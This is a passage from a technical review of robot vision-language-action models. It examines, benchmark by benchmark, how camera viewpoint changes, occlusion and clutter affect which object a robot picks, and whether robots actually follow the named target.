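| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped at every angle, even when the camera had not moved. For π0, it raised success by 15.7 points at 0 degrees and 13.3 points at 15 degrees. Relative robustness at 15 degrees rose from 25 to 37 per cent, so the modified policy still lost most of its success at that angle.

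Errors in the estimated orientation probably explain some of that loss. They averaged 2.5 degrees with the camera in its usual place and 9.4 degrees after a 15-degree turn. The larger error throws off the aim about as much as the 10-degree calibration error simulated in LIBERO-RIG. The estimated location was off by 27 centimetres after the same turn, but this did no harm because t cancels.

A simulated test shows that better estimates of the camera's position and orientation would not be enough. Li and colleagues trained CamVLA on views spaced 15 degrees apart and tested it on views in between. It succeeded in 51.4 per cent of trials with its own estimates and 52.3 per cent with the true values. When the training views were 45 degrees apart, the figures were 21.2 and 26.3 per cent. Even with the true values, success halved when the training views were further apart. Much of the damage must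 therefore come from how the network interprets the picture, which includes both recognising the object and judging how to grip it.

### What RoboView-Bias measured

In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of viewpoint by changing one visual property at a time. Their benchmark has 2,127 simulated task instances in which a robot must grasp a small block. They used 141 block colours, nine camera orientations with turns of up to 6 degrees, 21 camera positions in three rings above the workspace, and nine camera distances. They repeated these variations with different block shapes, starting positions and wordings of the instruction, and ran each instance five times.

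They measured sensitivity with a bias coefficient. For one set of conditions c and one visual property V, such as colour, it is:

bias(V | c) = σ / (μ + ε)

Here μ is the mean success rate across all values of that property, σ is the standard deviation of those success rates, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The reported coefficient is the average over all sets of conditions. A robot that succeeds equally often from every viewpoint scores zero.

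The coefficient depends heavily on the mean. A robot that succeeds 100, 80 and 60 per cent of the time from three viewpoints has a coefficient of about 20 per cent. One that succeeds 40, 20 and 0 per cent of the time has a coefficient of about 82 per cent, although its success rate varies by the same number of percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested three systems. In MOKA, which is modular, a VLM plans the task, Grounding DINO and SAM mark the objects, and the VLM then chooses points for the arm. The second, which they call Simple, has one VLM and a fixed set of rules for acting, with no separate grounding. The third is π0. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the bias coefficient in brackets.

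| System | Colour | Small camera turns | Camera position | Camera distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | 22.9 (139) | 56.2 (49) | 38.1 (92) | 68.9 (35) |
| MOKA with GPT-4o | 23.9 (135) | 71.7 (28) | 68.2 (40) | 70.5 (29) |
| Simple with Qwen-VL-Max | 47.8 (107) | 12.9 (197) | 38.1 (96) | 34.6 (93) |
| Simple with GPT-4o | 23.0 (137) | 0.0 (–) | 1.6 (175) | 1.4 (178) |
| π0 | 53.9 (38) | 57.8 (37) | 30.2 (85) | 44.2 (53) |

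π0 coped much better with small turns than with new camera positions. MOKA's results depended on its VLM, since replacing Qwen-VL-Max with GPT-4o raised success across camera positions from 38.1 to 68.2 per cent. Every system failed completely from some viewpoints, and some changed viewpoints gave better results than the original one.

The results only partly support the abstract's claim that viewpoint is the most critical factor. For both versions of MOKA, colour has a far higher bias coefficient than any camera change. The claim fits better with a second test, in which the team varied colour and camera position together in one fixed setting, with ten runs per combination. The coefficient in that test averaged 125 for position and 114 for colour. Nearly all of that gap comes from MOKA, which had 139 for position and 100 for colour. The two coefficients were almost equal for Simple, and colour's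 was slightly higher for π0.

The same test measured how much the colour bias changed from one camera position to another. Its standard deviation across positions was, on average, 57 per cent of its mean, while the equivalent figure for position bias across colours was 29.5 per cent. Colour bias varied much more than position bias for Simple (70 against 18 per cent) and π0 (58 against 19), but less for MOKA (42 against 51). Liu and colleagues conclude that viewpoint strongly amplifies colour bias, though a new viewpoint can also reduce it.

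None of these figures measures how often the robot picks the wrong object. To check that each scene was clear, the team asked GPT-4o whether the image contained a small solid object and a yellow box and whether a person could identify both. Human reviewers then checked the scenes again. With only a block and a box in view, the robot has no second block to take by mistake. It could miss the block, confuse it with the box or grip it badly, and the benchmark would count each of these as the same failure.

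The team did find a fault in MOKA's grounding. Its VLM described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" before passing the description to Grounding DINO. When the team replaced the colour word with the name of a similar colour, Grounding DINO's confidence rose noticeably in 17.8 per cent of cases, so the two models often named the same colour differently.

To correct this, Liu and colleagues added a step in which a VLM first lists the visible objects and their attributes, such as colour, size and position. The system then uses simple rules to pick the attribute that best separates the target from the rest, and rewrites the instruction, for example as "left red cube". This reduced MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5 per cent and helped the other two systems less. The researchers varied the block's colour and the wording of the instruction but kept the camera still,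 so the test does not show that clearer descriptions help when the camera moves.

### Finding the same object in a second view

More direct evidence about recognition comes from tests that show a VLM two photographs of the same place. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 questions about real indoor scenes. In the hardest task, the model is given a point marked in one photograph, such as a spot on a cup's handle, and has to give the coordinates of the same spot in another. The answer counts as correct if it lands inside the outline of the right object or part.

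People scored 93.6 per cent on this task and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4 per cent. On the whole benchmark, which also includes finding an object in a single photograph and judging whether a point is visible from elsewhere, people scored 91.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1 per cent.

When Gemini only had to select the matching point from several candidates, it was right 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for people. The model evidently recognised many matches that it could not give coordinates for, so a low pointing score reflects both failure to identify the object and inaccurate pointing. A 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering scored 39.3 per cent at pointing, while the version without that step scored 6.5 per cent. After training on 378,000 questions of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 per cent across the whole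 benchmark.

These models are from 2025, but newer ones also have trouble linking views. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve VLMs on counting the distinct objects of one type across two photographs of a scene. When both photographs showed the same objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 81.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 70.0 per cent. When each photograph also showed an object missing from the other, they scored 50.0 and 38.5 per cent. A model can do the first task by counting the objects in one photograph, but for the second it has to work out which objects appear in both.

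The team also edited an object or visual flaw into one photograph and asked twelve models whether the pair could still show the same scene. The correct answer was yes if the edited spot was out of sight in the other photograph, and no if both cameras should have seen it. All twelve models scored between 47.0 and 55.7 per cent, about what guessing would give, and two answered yes every time.

A robot needs this skill when it has to identify the same object in two views, for example if the external camera shows which of two mugs is nearer the sink and the wrist camera then has to find that mug up close. A robot with one camera can find a mug without this skill by matching the words "red mug" to each new image separately. GPT-5.5 scored 92.7 per cent on questions about which of two objects was closer to a third, so the weakness is specific to matching objects and checking views against each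 other.

### When cameras settle on different objects

Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, measured how often their system picks different objects in different cameras' images. The robot has to fetch a user's own cup, or another personal item, from among similar ones, and the user supplies about five photographs of it. In each camera's image, Grounding DINO finds all the cups, and another network compares them with the photographs. The system picks the cup that is the closest match for the most photographs. It then tints that cup red in the image, tracks it as the robot moves, and changes the instruction to the vision-language-action model from "my cup" to "the red cup".

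On a real arm with three cameras, π0.5 succeeded in 30.0 per cent of trials that only required it to select the item, about what a random choice among three objects would give. With the tint, it succeeded in 80.0 per cent. In tasks that also involved picking up and placing the item, success rose from 18.8 to 58.8 per cent with the tint.

But the system chooses an object separately for each camera. If something hides part of the cup from the side camera, the system may pick another cup in that view while following the right one in the front view. The VLA then receives images with different cups tinted red. In a simulator with three cameras, 38.4 per cent of episodes failed, and such conflicts made up 59.2 per cent of those failures, or about 23 per cent of all episodes. On the real arm, 31.9 per cent of episodes failed, and conflicts made up 50.9 per cent of those failures, or about 16 per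 cent of all episodes. In the remaining failures, the system had marked the right object but the VLA failed to carry out the movement.

The cameras stayed fixed during these tests, so the results show how often views from fixed cameras can conflict when objects look alike, but not how much moving a camera adds. They also do not show how often a conflict ended with the robot grasping the wrong cup. Lee and colleagues say such a conflict can push the robot towards the wrong object or make its movements unstable.

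In *CoRe-VLA* (2026), Pan, Wang and colleagues trained three VLAs on five tasks with a real arm, then moved the external camera by 0.4 to 1.6 metres. They kept it pointed at the table and left the wrist camera unchanged. They sorted the failures into trials in which the robot achieved nothing useful, such as a missed grasp, and trials in which it handled something competently but did the wrong thing. In one trial of the second kind, the robot grasped a tape measure while the lid of the basket it belonged in was still closed. In another, it had to take the object closest to the basket but took the cup in view of its wrist camera.

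The table gives results for π0.5, with 30 trials per row. The last column shows success with a remedy that redraws the external image.

| External camera moved by | Success | Wrong action | Failed movement | Success with redrawn image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 96.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 m | 66.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 m | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% |
| 1.2 m | 23.3% | 66.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
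| 1.6 m | 13.3% | 76.7% | 10.0% | 83.3% |

As the camera moved further, failed movements stayed rare and wrong actions became the main type of failure. The other two VLAs followed the same pattern. One likely reason is that the wrist camera still guides the last part of the reach, so the robot can grasp whatever it approaches. Pan and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies too much on the wrist view once the external view becomes unfamiliar. They inferred this from its behaviour and did not test it by blocking the wrist camera.

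The "wrong action" column is an upper limit on wrong choices of object, because it also includes steps done in the wrong order. The task that best isolates object choice is taking the object closest to the basket. On that task, π0.5 succeeded in all six trials with the camera moved 0.4 metres, in three at 0.8 metres and in none at 1.2 metres, and every failure at those distances was a wrong action. These moves are much larger than a knock to a tripod would cause. If the camera starts 0.8 metres from the mug, even a 0.4-metre move swings it about 29 degrees around the mug.

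The remedy uses a depth camera to turn the scene into coloured 3D points, then redraws them from the camera's training position. A small network cleans up the result. At 1.6 metres, this reduced wrong actions from 76.7 to 13.3 per cent of trials. It is the only camera remedy here with a measured effect on something close to the robot's choice. It needs accurate depth readings and the camera's new position, and it cannot restore surfaces that the moved camera does not capture.

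### Training for cameras that move

The remedy in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* works during training and needs no information about the camera afterwards. The team showed π0.5 pairs of images taken at the same instant by different cameras. Because the scene is identical, the right movement is too, so they added a penalty whenever the two predictions differed:

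penalty = λ × |v₁ − v₂|²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the model's predictions from the two images as it refines random noise into a movement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The policy described earlier had learned from the same images without this penalty. With the penalty, success with cameras in new positions rose from 48 to 67 of 90 real trials, while success from familiar positions barely changed (from 80 to 79 of 90). On the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand, success from new positions rose from 5 to 14 of 30 trials. The 95 per cent intervals for the two overall results from new positions do not overlap, but those for the headphones overlap slightly.

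The penalty helped only when the paired images showed the same moment. In LIBERO-Plus, it raised the policy's success rate with altered cameras from 79.8 to 87.2 per cent, but when the team applied it to images of different moments, success fell to 25.8 per cent. In a version trained with cameras raised by 8 degrees, the penalty also made results worse at 15 degrees.

This training mainly addresses reaching to the wrong place. The real tasks involved one battery, one laptop and one pair of headphones, so the robot had little to choose between. Most of the remaining headphone failures were errors in the final alignment. The team hid the wrist camera's images throughout, which rules out conflicts between cameras.

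*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the policy the position of each camera. An added network combines all the images, and the direction from which each part of them was seen, into one description of the scene. During training, the network has to predict the view from other cameras, which forces it to link the views. π0.5 then uses this description alongside its normal images.

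On 16 simulated two-armed tasks with four cameras, moving the cameras lowered the success rate of ordinary π0.5 from 48.88 to 32.88 per cent, and that of VersaCamVLA from 53.44 to 52.63 per cent. When the cameras swung 60 to 90 degrees around the workspace, VersaCamVLA still succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time, while π0.5 fell to 30.1 per cent. On a real robot, with 60 trials per condition, moving the cameras lowered π0.5's success rate from 41.7 to 13.3 per cent, while VersaCamVLA's rose from 53.3 to 58.3 per cent.

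The policy also tolerated errors in the camera position and angle it was given. When the team added random errors of typically 2 degrees and 2 centimetres along each axis, success fell by 0.4 points. With errors of 5 degrees and 5 centimetres, it fell by 2.2 points. In a modular system, a 5-degree error would put the hand 7 centimetres off target at a distance of 0.8 metres. VersaCamVLA is probably less sensitive to these errors because it does not compute the reach directly from the camera's position and can correct its movement with each new image.

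Linking the views could in principle reduce all three kinds of failure, but Han and colleagues report only success rates. The results for individual tasks hint at whether moving the cameras affects which object the model chooses. With the cameras moved, ordinary π0.5's success rate fell by 43 points when ordering blocks by colour and 38 when ordering them by size, but only 8 when opening a laptop. VersaCamVLA lost 5 points on the colour task and gained 8 on the size task. Confusing one block with another could explain π0.5's large losses on the ordering tasks. Poor aim could also explain them, since ordering blocks takes several accurate placements, and π0.5 also lost 38 points when stacking three blocks. A record of which block the gripper took first would help separate the two explanations.

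## How do occlusion and clutter change the choice?

When the camera moves, a cereal box that stood beside the red mug may cover half of it, and the robot has to recognise the mug from what is left. Dimmer light changes how the mug looks, but occlusion removes part of it from the image. Clutter adds objects that can hide part of the target, resemble it or get in the gripper's way.

### What a hidden half takes away

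The information the model loses depends on which part of an object the box covers. Covering a mug's handle hides the part that distinguishes it from a tin, and covering the labels on two jars may make them look identical. Even a box that covers nothing distinctive replaces part of the mug's outline with its own straight edge.

When an object is partly hidden, the visible part can match the instruction less well than a distractor does. Suppose a red mug stands beside a red tin, and a model scores each object by how many features of a red mug are visible: the colour, a round rim and a handle. In full view, the mug scores 3 and the tin scores 2. If a box hides the handle, they tie at 2. If it also hides the rim, the mug scores 1 and the model picks the tin, although the tin looks the same as before. Real models use more complex scoring, but their scores also depend on what is visible.

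Occlusion can also move the mark even when the model chooses the right object. If a box hides the right half of the 60-pixel mug, the centre of the visible half is 15 pixels left of the mug's true centre. At 0.8 metres, that moves the grasp point by 2 centimetres. A predicted bounding box that fits the visible half exactly has an IoU of only 0.5 with a bounding box around the whole mug.

People usually fill in the hidden part of an object without effort. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs can do the same. The researchers pasted one computer-generated object into each of 1,365 photographs, often covering part of something that had been fully visible. In one task, the model had to choose the correct description of the complete object from four that differed mainly in the hidden part. The 22 models averaged 57.3 per cent when less than a fifth of the object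 was hidden, and 36.8 per cent when two fifths or more was. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Across all levels of occlusion, people scored 91.3 per cent and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.3 per cent.

Most of the 12 open models also recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as partly hidden. A model that treats the visible part as the whole object could easily mistake a mug with a covered handle for a tin. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

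### When two objects become one

To draw a mask, the model has to find where one object ends and the next begins. It can use changes in colour, texture or depth, but two touching mugs of the same colour may show very little change at the border.

If the model merges two such mugs, each 60 pixels wide, the mask is 120 pixels wide and its centre falls where they meet. That is 30 pixels from the centre of the correct mug, or 4 centimetres on the counter, which puts the grasp point at the mug's edge. The merged shape also appears 16 centimetres wide, wider than many grippers can open.

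*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* describes a real case in which a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of a mustard bottle and the system merged the two in the external camera's view. The gripper then approached imprecisely and hit the mustard bottle, which was the target. An observer who recorded only the first object touched would count this as a correct choice, even though the system had marked the target incorrectly.

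Occlusion can also split the view of an object into separate pieces, for example when a spatula lies across a mug. *OVAL-Grasp* (2025) reports that two shape-based methods often misidentified an object's parts when clutter left only disconnected pieces of it in view.

### Wrong objects in 1,000 crowded scenes

The most direct evidence about wrong choices in clutter comes from *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026). Guru, Argus and colleagues built 1,000 simulated indoor scenes in which a robot had to pick up a named object within about 20 seconds. They moved other graspable objects close to the target and kept only scenes in which a planner with full knowledge of the scene could still lift the target. In another 1,000 scenes, they placed the clutter on top of the target.

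The models tested were four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and DreamZero, a world action model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to move. All five were trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, but not on these tasks. The table gives success rates.

| Policy | Clutter around the target | Clutter on top of the target |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
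| π0-FAST | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| π0.5 | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| DreamZero | 18.0% | 13.8% |

Every policy succeeded less than half as often when five or more objects were near the target as when none were.

To find out why the policies failed, the team labelled 611 videos of π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no graspable object | 177 | 29.0% |
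| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 25.7% |
| Reached the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26.0% |
| Went for the right object but hit clutter | 26 | 4.3% |
| Lifted the right object | 92 | 15.1% |

The wrong-object rate was therefore about 26 per cent overall, and the team reports 30 per cent in cluttered scenes. Wrong-object errors accounted for almost all of the drop in success between scenes with at most one object near the target and scenes with more. The label covers any contact with another object, so it may include some attempts in which the robot only brushed against a neighbouring object.

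Choosing correctly would not have been enough to make these policies reliable. They went for the right object in 277 of the 611 runs and lifted it in 92 of those, or 33.2 per cent. If the 157 robots that touched a wrong object had gone for the right one and lifted it equally often, the success rate would have been:

(277 + 157) / 611 × 0.332 = 0.236

That is about 24 per cent, up from 15. The 177 runs without contact are harder to interpret, because the robot may have failed to find the target or failed to reach it.

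TiPToP, a modular system, succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of the five policies, but its success rate also fell significantly as clutter increased. It uses a depth camera, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from the modular design.

Guru and colleagues suspect that the training data is the main cause. They had Claude Fable 5.1 count the objects near the target in 396 DROID recordings. It found at most one in 41 per cent of the recordings and five or more in only 9 per cent. The policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero all succeeded in 38 of the 1,000 scenes, compared with about five if their successes were independent. This fits a shared gap in training, but it could also mean that some scenes are easier. The team did not retrain any policy on crowded scenes to check.

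They also tested a target that disappears completely. Two upside-down mugs fell onto a table, one of them covering a ball, and the robot had to lift that mug. The policies they tried have no memory of earlier images and succeeded in at most 0.3 per cent of runs. They then had the VLM Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 point to the right mug and a separate policy grasp it, which raised success to 28.2 per cent. Picking a mug at random gave 17.3 per cent. Since a random pick is right half the time, the grasping policy must succeed in about 35 per cent of attempts when given the right mug, which implies that the VLM chose correctly about 82 per cent of the time.

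### Why the labels still need a person

Labelling videos by hand is slow, so Guru and colleagues tested whether VLMs could do it. Each model received eight frames from a run and a picture with the target outlined in red, and had to choose one of the five outcomes. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 51.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 51.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1. Always choosing the most common outcome, no contact, would have been right 29 per cent of the time.

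These mistakes would distort a measured wrong-object rate. Gemini 3.1 labelled 257 runs as wrong-object cases, but only 126 were. Its labels would give a wrong-object rate of 42 per cent, compared with 26 per cent from the human labels. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would give 31 per cent, which is closer only because its errors partly cancel out. It missed 53 of the 157 real cases and added 87 false ones. It also labelled only 12 of the 92 successes correctly, and most of the others as failed grasps.

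### Finding partly hidden objects in photographs

Tests on photographs can examine a model's choice of object without involving a robot arm. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 VLMs to draw a box around an object described in words, and 150 of its 1,005 examples involve occlusion. Most of the pictures contain at least five objects of the target's type, so naming the type is not enough to identify the target. The boxes were scored at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

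The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 72.7 per cent on the occlusion examples, while the version with 8 billion parameters scored 56.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3. Some of Gemini's errors may have been badly fitting boxes around the right object, since it also did poorly on objects in full view. The largest Qwen model scored slightly higher on the occlusion examples than on telling similar objects apart (69.6 per cent). The benchmark has no matching pictures with the obstruction removed, so these scores do not show how many errors occlusion caused.

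Another 201 descriptions matched nothing in the picture. Most models, including the largest Qwen3-VL, scored zero on these because they always drew a box around something. If a cereal box hid the red mug completely, such a model would probably mark another object. Letting the models reason before answering helped somewhat, but their scores stayed low. The newer GPT-6 Astra also often gave locations for objects that weren't there in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

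In *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on crowds of people and traffic seen from drones. On photographs with an average of 23 people, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average precision of 15.3 per cent for finding them. ChatRex-7B, which chooses among regions proposed by a separate detector, scored 52.0 per cent. Training it on crowded scenes raised this to 67.4 per cent, and teaching it to link each region's features more closely to words raised it to 72.8 per cent. The task was to find everyone, so a low score can mean missed people as well as wrong boxes. The team did not separate the effects of occlusion and small size.

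### When the mark is right but the grasp fails

Clutter can cause failures mainly after the robot has found the target. In *GeoLanG*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes a phrase, a colour image and a depth map, and outputs a mask and a grasp. They tested it on a real robot arm in 40 trials with objects spread apart and 40 with objects packed together. Every scene contained a distractor of the same type as the target.

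| Scene | Marked the right object | Grasped it | Grasps per correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread apart | 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 97% |
| Packed together | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 75% |

(Two of these totals differ by one from the sum of the results for individual objects, which is too little to matter here.)

Packing the objects together lowered the success rate from 82.5 to 60 per cent. Most of the loss came from the grasp, since the rate would have fallen only to about 78 per cent (32/40 × 33/34) if packing had affected only the marking. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to sensor noise, calibration errors and occlusion.

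In the scenes built by Guru and colleagues, by contrast, most of the added failures came from choosing the wrong object. Training may explain the difference, since GeoLanG learned to mark named objects on cluttered tables, whereas the recordings used to train the five policies rarely show a target with other objects close around it. Sui and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition accuracy fell by only a few points in the most cluttered scenes.

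### Working out what is in the way

Sometimes a robot should pick up another object before the one it was told to grasp. If a stapler lies under a toy propeller, and a toy gun lies on the propeller, a robot told to grasp the stapler should remove the gun first. Anyone measuring the wrong-object rate has to count the gun as a correct choice.

Jiao, Bortolon and colleagues, in *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping*, created a benchmark called UNOBench for this problem and a VLM called UNOGrasp. They represent each scene as a graph, with an arrow from every blocked object to whatever blocks it. The model starts at the target, follows the arrows and lists the objects at the end of each path, which the robot can remove straight away.

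In the easy scenes, a single object blocks the target. In the medium scenes, several objects block it directly, or there are up to two chains in which the blocker is itself blocked. The hard scenes have longer chains or more of them. The next table gives results on photographs of real scenes with instructions in words. The score is F1, which is high only when the list includes the right objects and few wrong ones. For scenes with nothing in the way, the score is the share of correct answers.

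| Model | Nothing in the way | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNOGrasp | 70.0 | 71.3 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 35.1 | 61.4 | 36.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0 | 21.7 | 15.5 | 12.1 |

The two general models' outputs often included obstructions that did not exist. A robot that acted on these outputs would pick up a distractor even when it could have reached the target directly.

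The team also gave the models pictures with a number printed on every object, so they didn't have to match words to objects. UNOGrasp's scores rose to 77.2, 64.4 and 63.9 on the three levels. It gained 6 points in easy scenes but 24 in hard ones, so much of UNOGrasp's difficulty with hard scenes came from finding the objects rather than working out the order. The printed numbers barely changed Gemini's scores, so its main problem was probably the reasoning.

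On a real robot arm, with ten scenes at each difficulty level, UNOGrasp succeeded in 8 easy, 3 medium and 4 hard scenes, and Gemini succeeded in 8, 3 and 1. A trial counted as a success only if the robot removed everything in the right order and then grasped the target. UNOGrasp's lead in the hard scenes could be luck, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rates overlap, at 17 to 69 per cent for UNOGrasp and 2 to 40 per cent for Gemini.

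### Hidden parts or extra objects?

Crowding a table usually hides more of the target, adds distractors and leaves less room for the gripper, so a drop in success may have any of these causes. In *CLARO* (2026), for example, a system of VLM agents controlled a real arm and succeeded in 97.5 per cent of trials with up to seven well-spaced objects, and in 80.0 per cent with eight or more packed closely. The crowded scenes also hid more of the target, sometimes all of it.

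The number of objects alone is a poor predictor of how much clutter reduces success. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) raised the number of distractors from 0 to 18. Success fell steeply when the added objects were easy to confuse with the target. But when the task was to put a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of extra objects slightly improved success, possibly because the models had trained on scenes full of objects. Larger numbers then reduced it.

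In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the causes. They generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 distractors, kept a gap between objects and hid at most half of the target. The clutter lowered π0's success rate from 71 to 47 per cent and that of CogACT, another VLA, from 74 to 48 per cent. Success fell as the number of distractors rose to five, then levelled off. It also fell sharply as the hidden share of the target rose from zero to about 20 per cent, then roughly stabilised.

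This suggests hiding even a small part of an object can matter. But the team sorted the same scenes both times, and a scene with more distractors is also more likely to have one in front of the target. The results are also success rates rather than counts of wrong choices, although the videos show some clear wrong choices, such as a robot grasping a screwdriver instead of a spoon. Rasouli and colleagues saw such confusion on a real robot arm with only one distractor on the table.

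Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, controlled the hidden part more directly. They placed one extra object between the external camera and something the robot needed, and measured:

hidden share = (area in full view − visible area) / area in full view

The obstructed tasks excluded obstructing objects that could be confused with those in the task, and were checked to confirm that a recorded demonstration still worked. Without a wrist camera, π0.5's success rate fell from 90.0 per cent on the ordinary tasks to 40.6 per cent across 2,000 obstructed ones, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 95.8 to 48.0. π0.5 succeeded in 68 per cent of tasks when the obstruction hid the place where the object belonged, 30 per cent when it hid the object itself, and 10 per cent when both were partly hidden. These three groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap between them may reflect how hard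 the tasks were without the obstruction.

The result looks very different from that in *LIBERO-VPro*, where hiding a quarter or more of the target barely affected π0.5. The wrist camera probably explains much of the difference. In *LIBERO-Occ*, adding the wrist view raised the models' success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points on ordinary tasks and by 22 to 46 points on obstructed ones. Li and colleagues trained a model to generate the missing wrist view from the external image, and it succeeded in 65.1 per cent of the obstructed tasks without a second camera.

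*LIBERO-Occ* labels the least obstructed quarter of each task set "light", but the maximum hidden share in that quarter was still 37 to 60 per cent, depending on the set. The benchmark therefore can't confirm the sharp early drop that Rasouli and colleagues found. The obstruction is also an extra object, and the benchmark didn't test the same object off to one side, where it would block nothing, so the effect of occlusion can't be separated from the effect of adding an object.

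Other tests leave similar gaps. Liu and colleagues added only one object to each photograph, so the number of added objects stayed the same as the hidden share rose, but they used different photographs at each level. UNOBench records how much of each object is hidden by its neighbours, but Jiao and colleagues report results by the number and length of the chains. The polygons in *LIBERO-MOR* are sized as a share of the whole image, not of the target.

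None of these studies hid the same target in small steps, kept everything else fixed and recorded which object the robot chose. A simulator could do this by sliding a box across the red mug, hiding another 5 per cent of the mug each time. Running the scene again with the box beside the mug would show how much of the effect comes from having one more object on the counter.

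## Does stable behaviour show that the robot found the named object?

Suppose the red mug stood in the same spot on the counter in every training demonstration. A robot could learn to reach for that spot without learning what "red mug" means. It would then pick up the red mug in dim or pink light, and with a blue mug nearby. Its flip rate would be close to zero and its relative robustness close to 100 per cent, even though it had never matched the words to an object. If someone swapped the two mugs, it would pick up the blue one whatever the lighting.

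The high success rates under altered lighting in LIBERO-Plus could come from a habit like this or from recognising the target. Changing only the lighting doesn't show which. Several teams have instead changed the words of the instruction, the target's position or the target itself.

### How a fixed layout teaches a habit

A VLA learns by copying demonstrations. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe how likely it is to take action a, given an image o and an instruction l, as:

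P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(a | o) is how likely the action is given the picture alone, and P(l | a, o) is how likely the instruction is given that action and the picture. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the instruction adds no information beyond the picture, and P(a | o, l) equals P(a | o). A network that ignores the instruction then fits the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

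Similarly, a robot can rely on an object's position instead of recognising it. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that LIBERO's objects start within regions only 2 to 5 centimetres wide. A robot that moves its hand to the middle of the region will end up close to the object without having to recognise it.

Larger datasets do not necessarily remove such shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes them to a lack of variety within each of the collections that make up a large dataset, and to big differences between the collections. For example, if one laboratory filmed all its mug tasks under a warm lamp and another filmed all its plate tasks in daylight, the colour of the light would predict the task. A robot trained on both might reach for a plate instead of a mug in daylight, even if the mug was easy to recognise.

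### Taking the words away

Fang and colleagues ran three VLAs on the standard LIBERO tasks with and without an instruction. The table gives success rates. In the Object set, the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. In the Goal set, the scene stays the same across tasks, and the instruction is the main thing that distinguishes them.

| Model | With instruction, all tasks | No instruction, all tasks | No instruction, Object set | No instruction, Goal set |
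|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object set without instructions as with them (98.4 per cent). On the Goal set, it scored 10 per cent without instructions, which a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues ran the same kind of test and also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction on the Object set. They report a large drop only on the set of long tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured 85.0 per cent. The two results are hard to reconcile, but one would expect a large drop on the Goal set if the model normally infers the task from the scene.

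OpenVLA-OFT was also one of the models that coped well with altered lighting. But it can complete most LIBERO tasks without being told what to pick up, so this result is weak evidence that it recognised the target under the new light.

Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions. That is too strong for π0, whose success rate fell by four fifths when it was given no instruction. But the drop doesn't prove that π0 normally uses the words to find the object, because a missing instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which could lower success on its own.

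### Naming a different object

Fei and colleagues also kept the scene the same but changed the target. For example, they asked for the butter where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task, such as putting the soup in the basket.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks, around this test. In each run, they recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether it touched the object from the original training task. It could touch both.

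| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the object from training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

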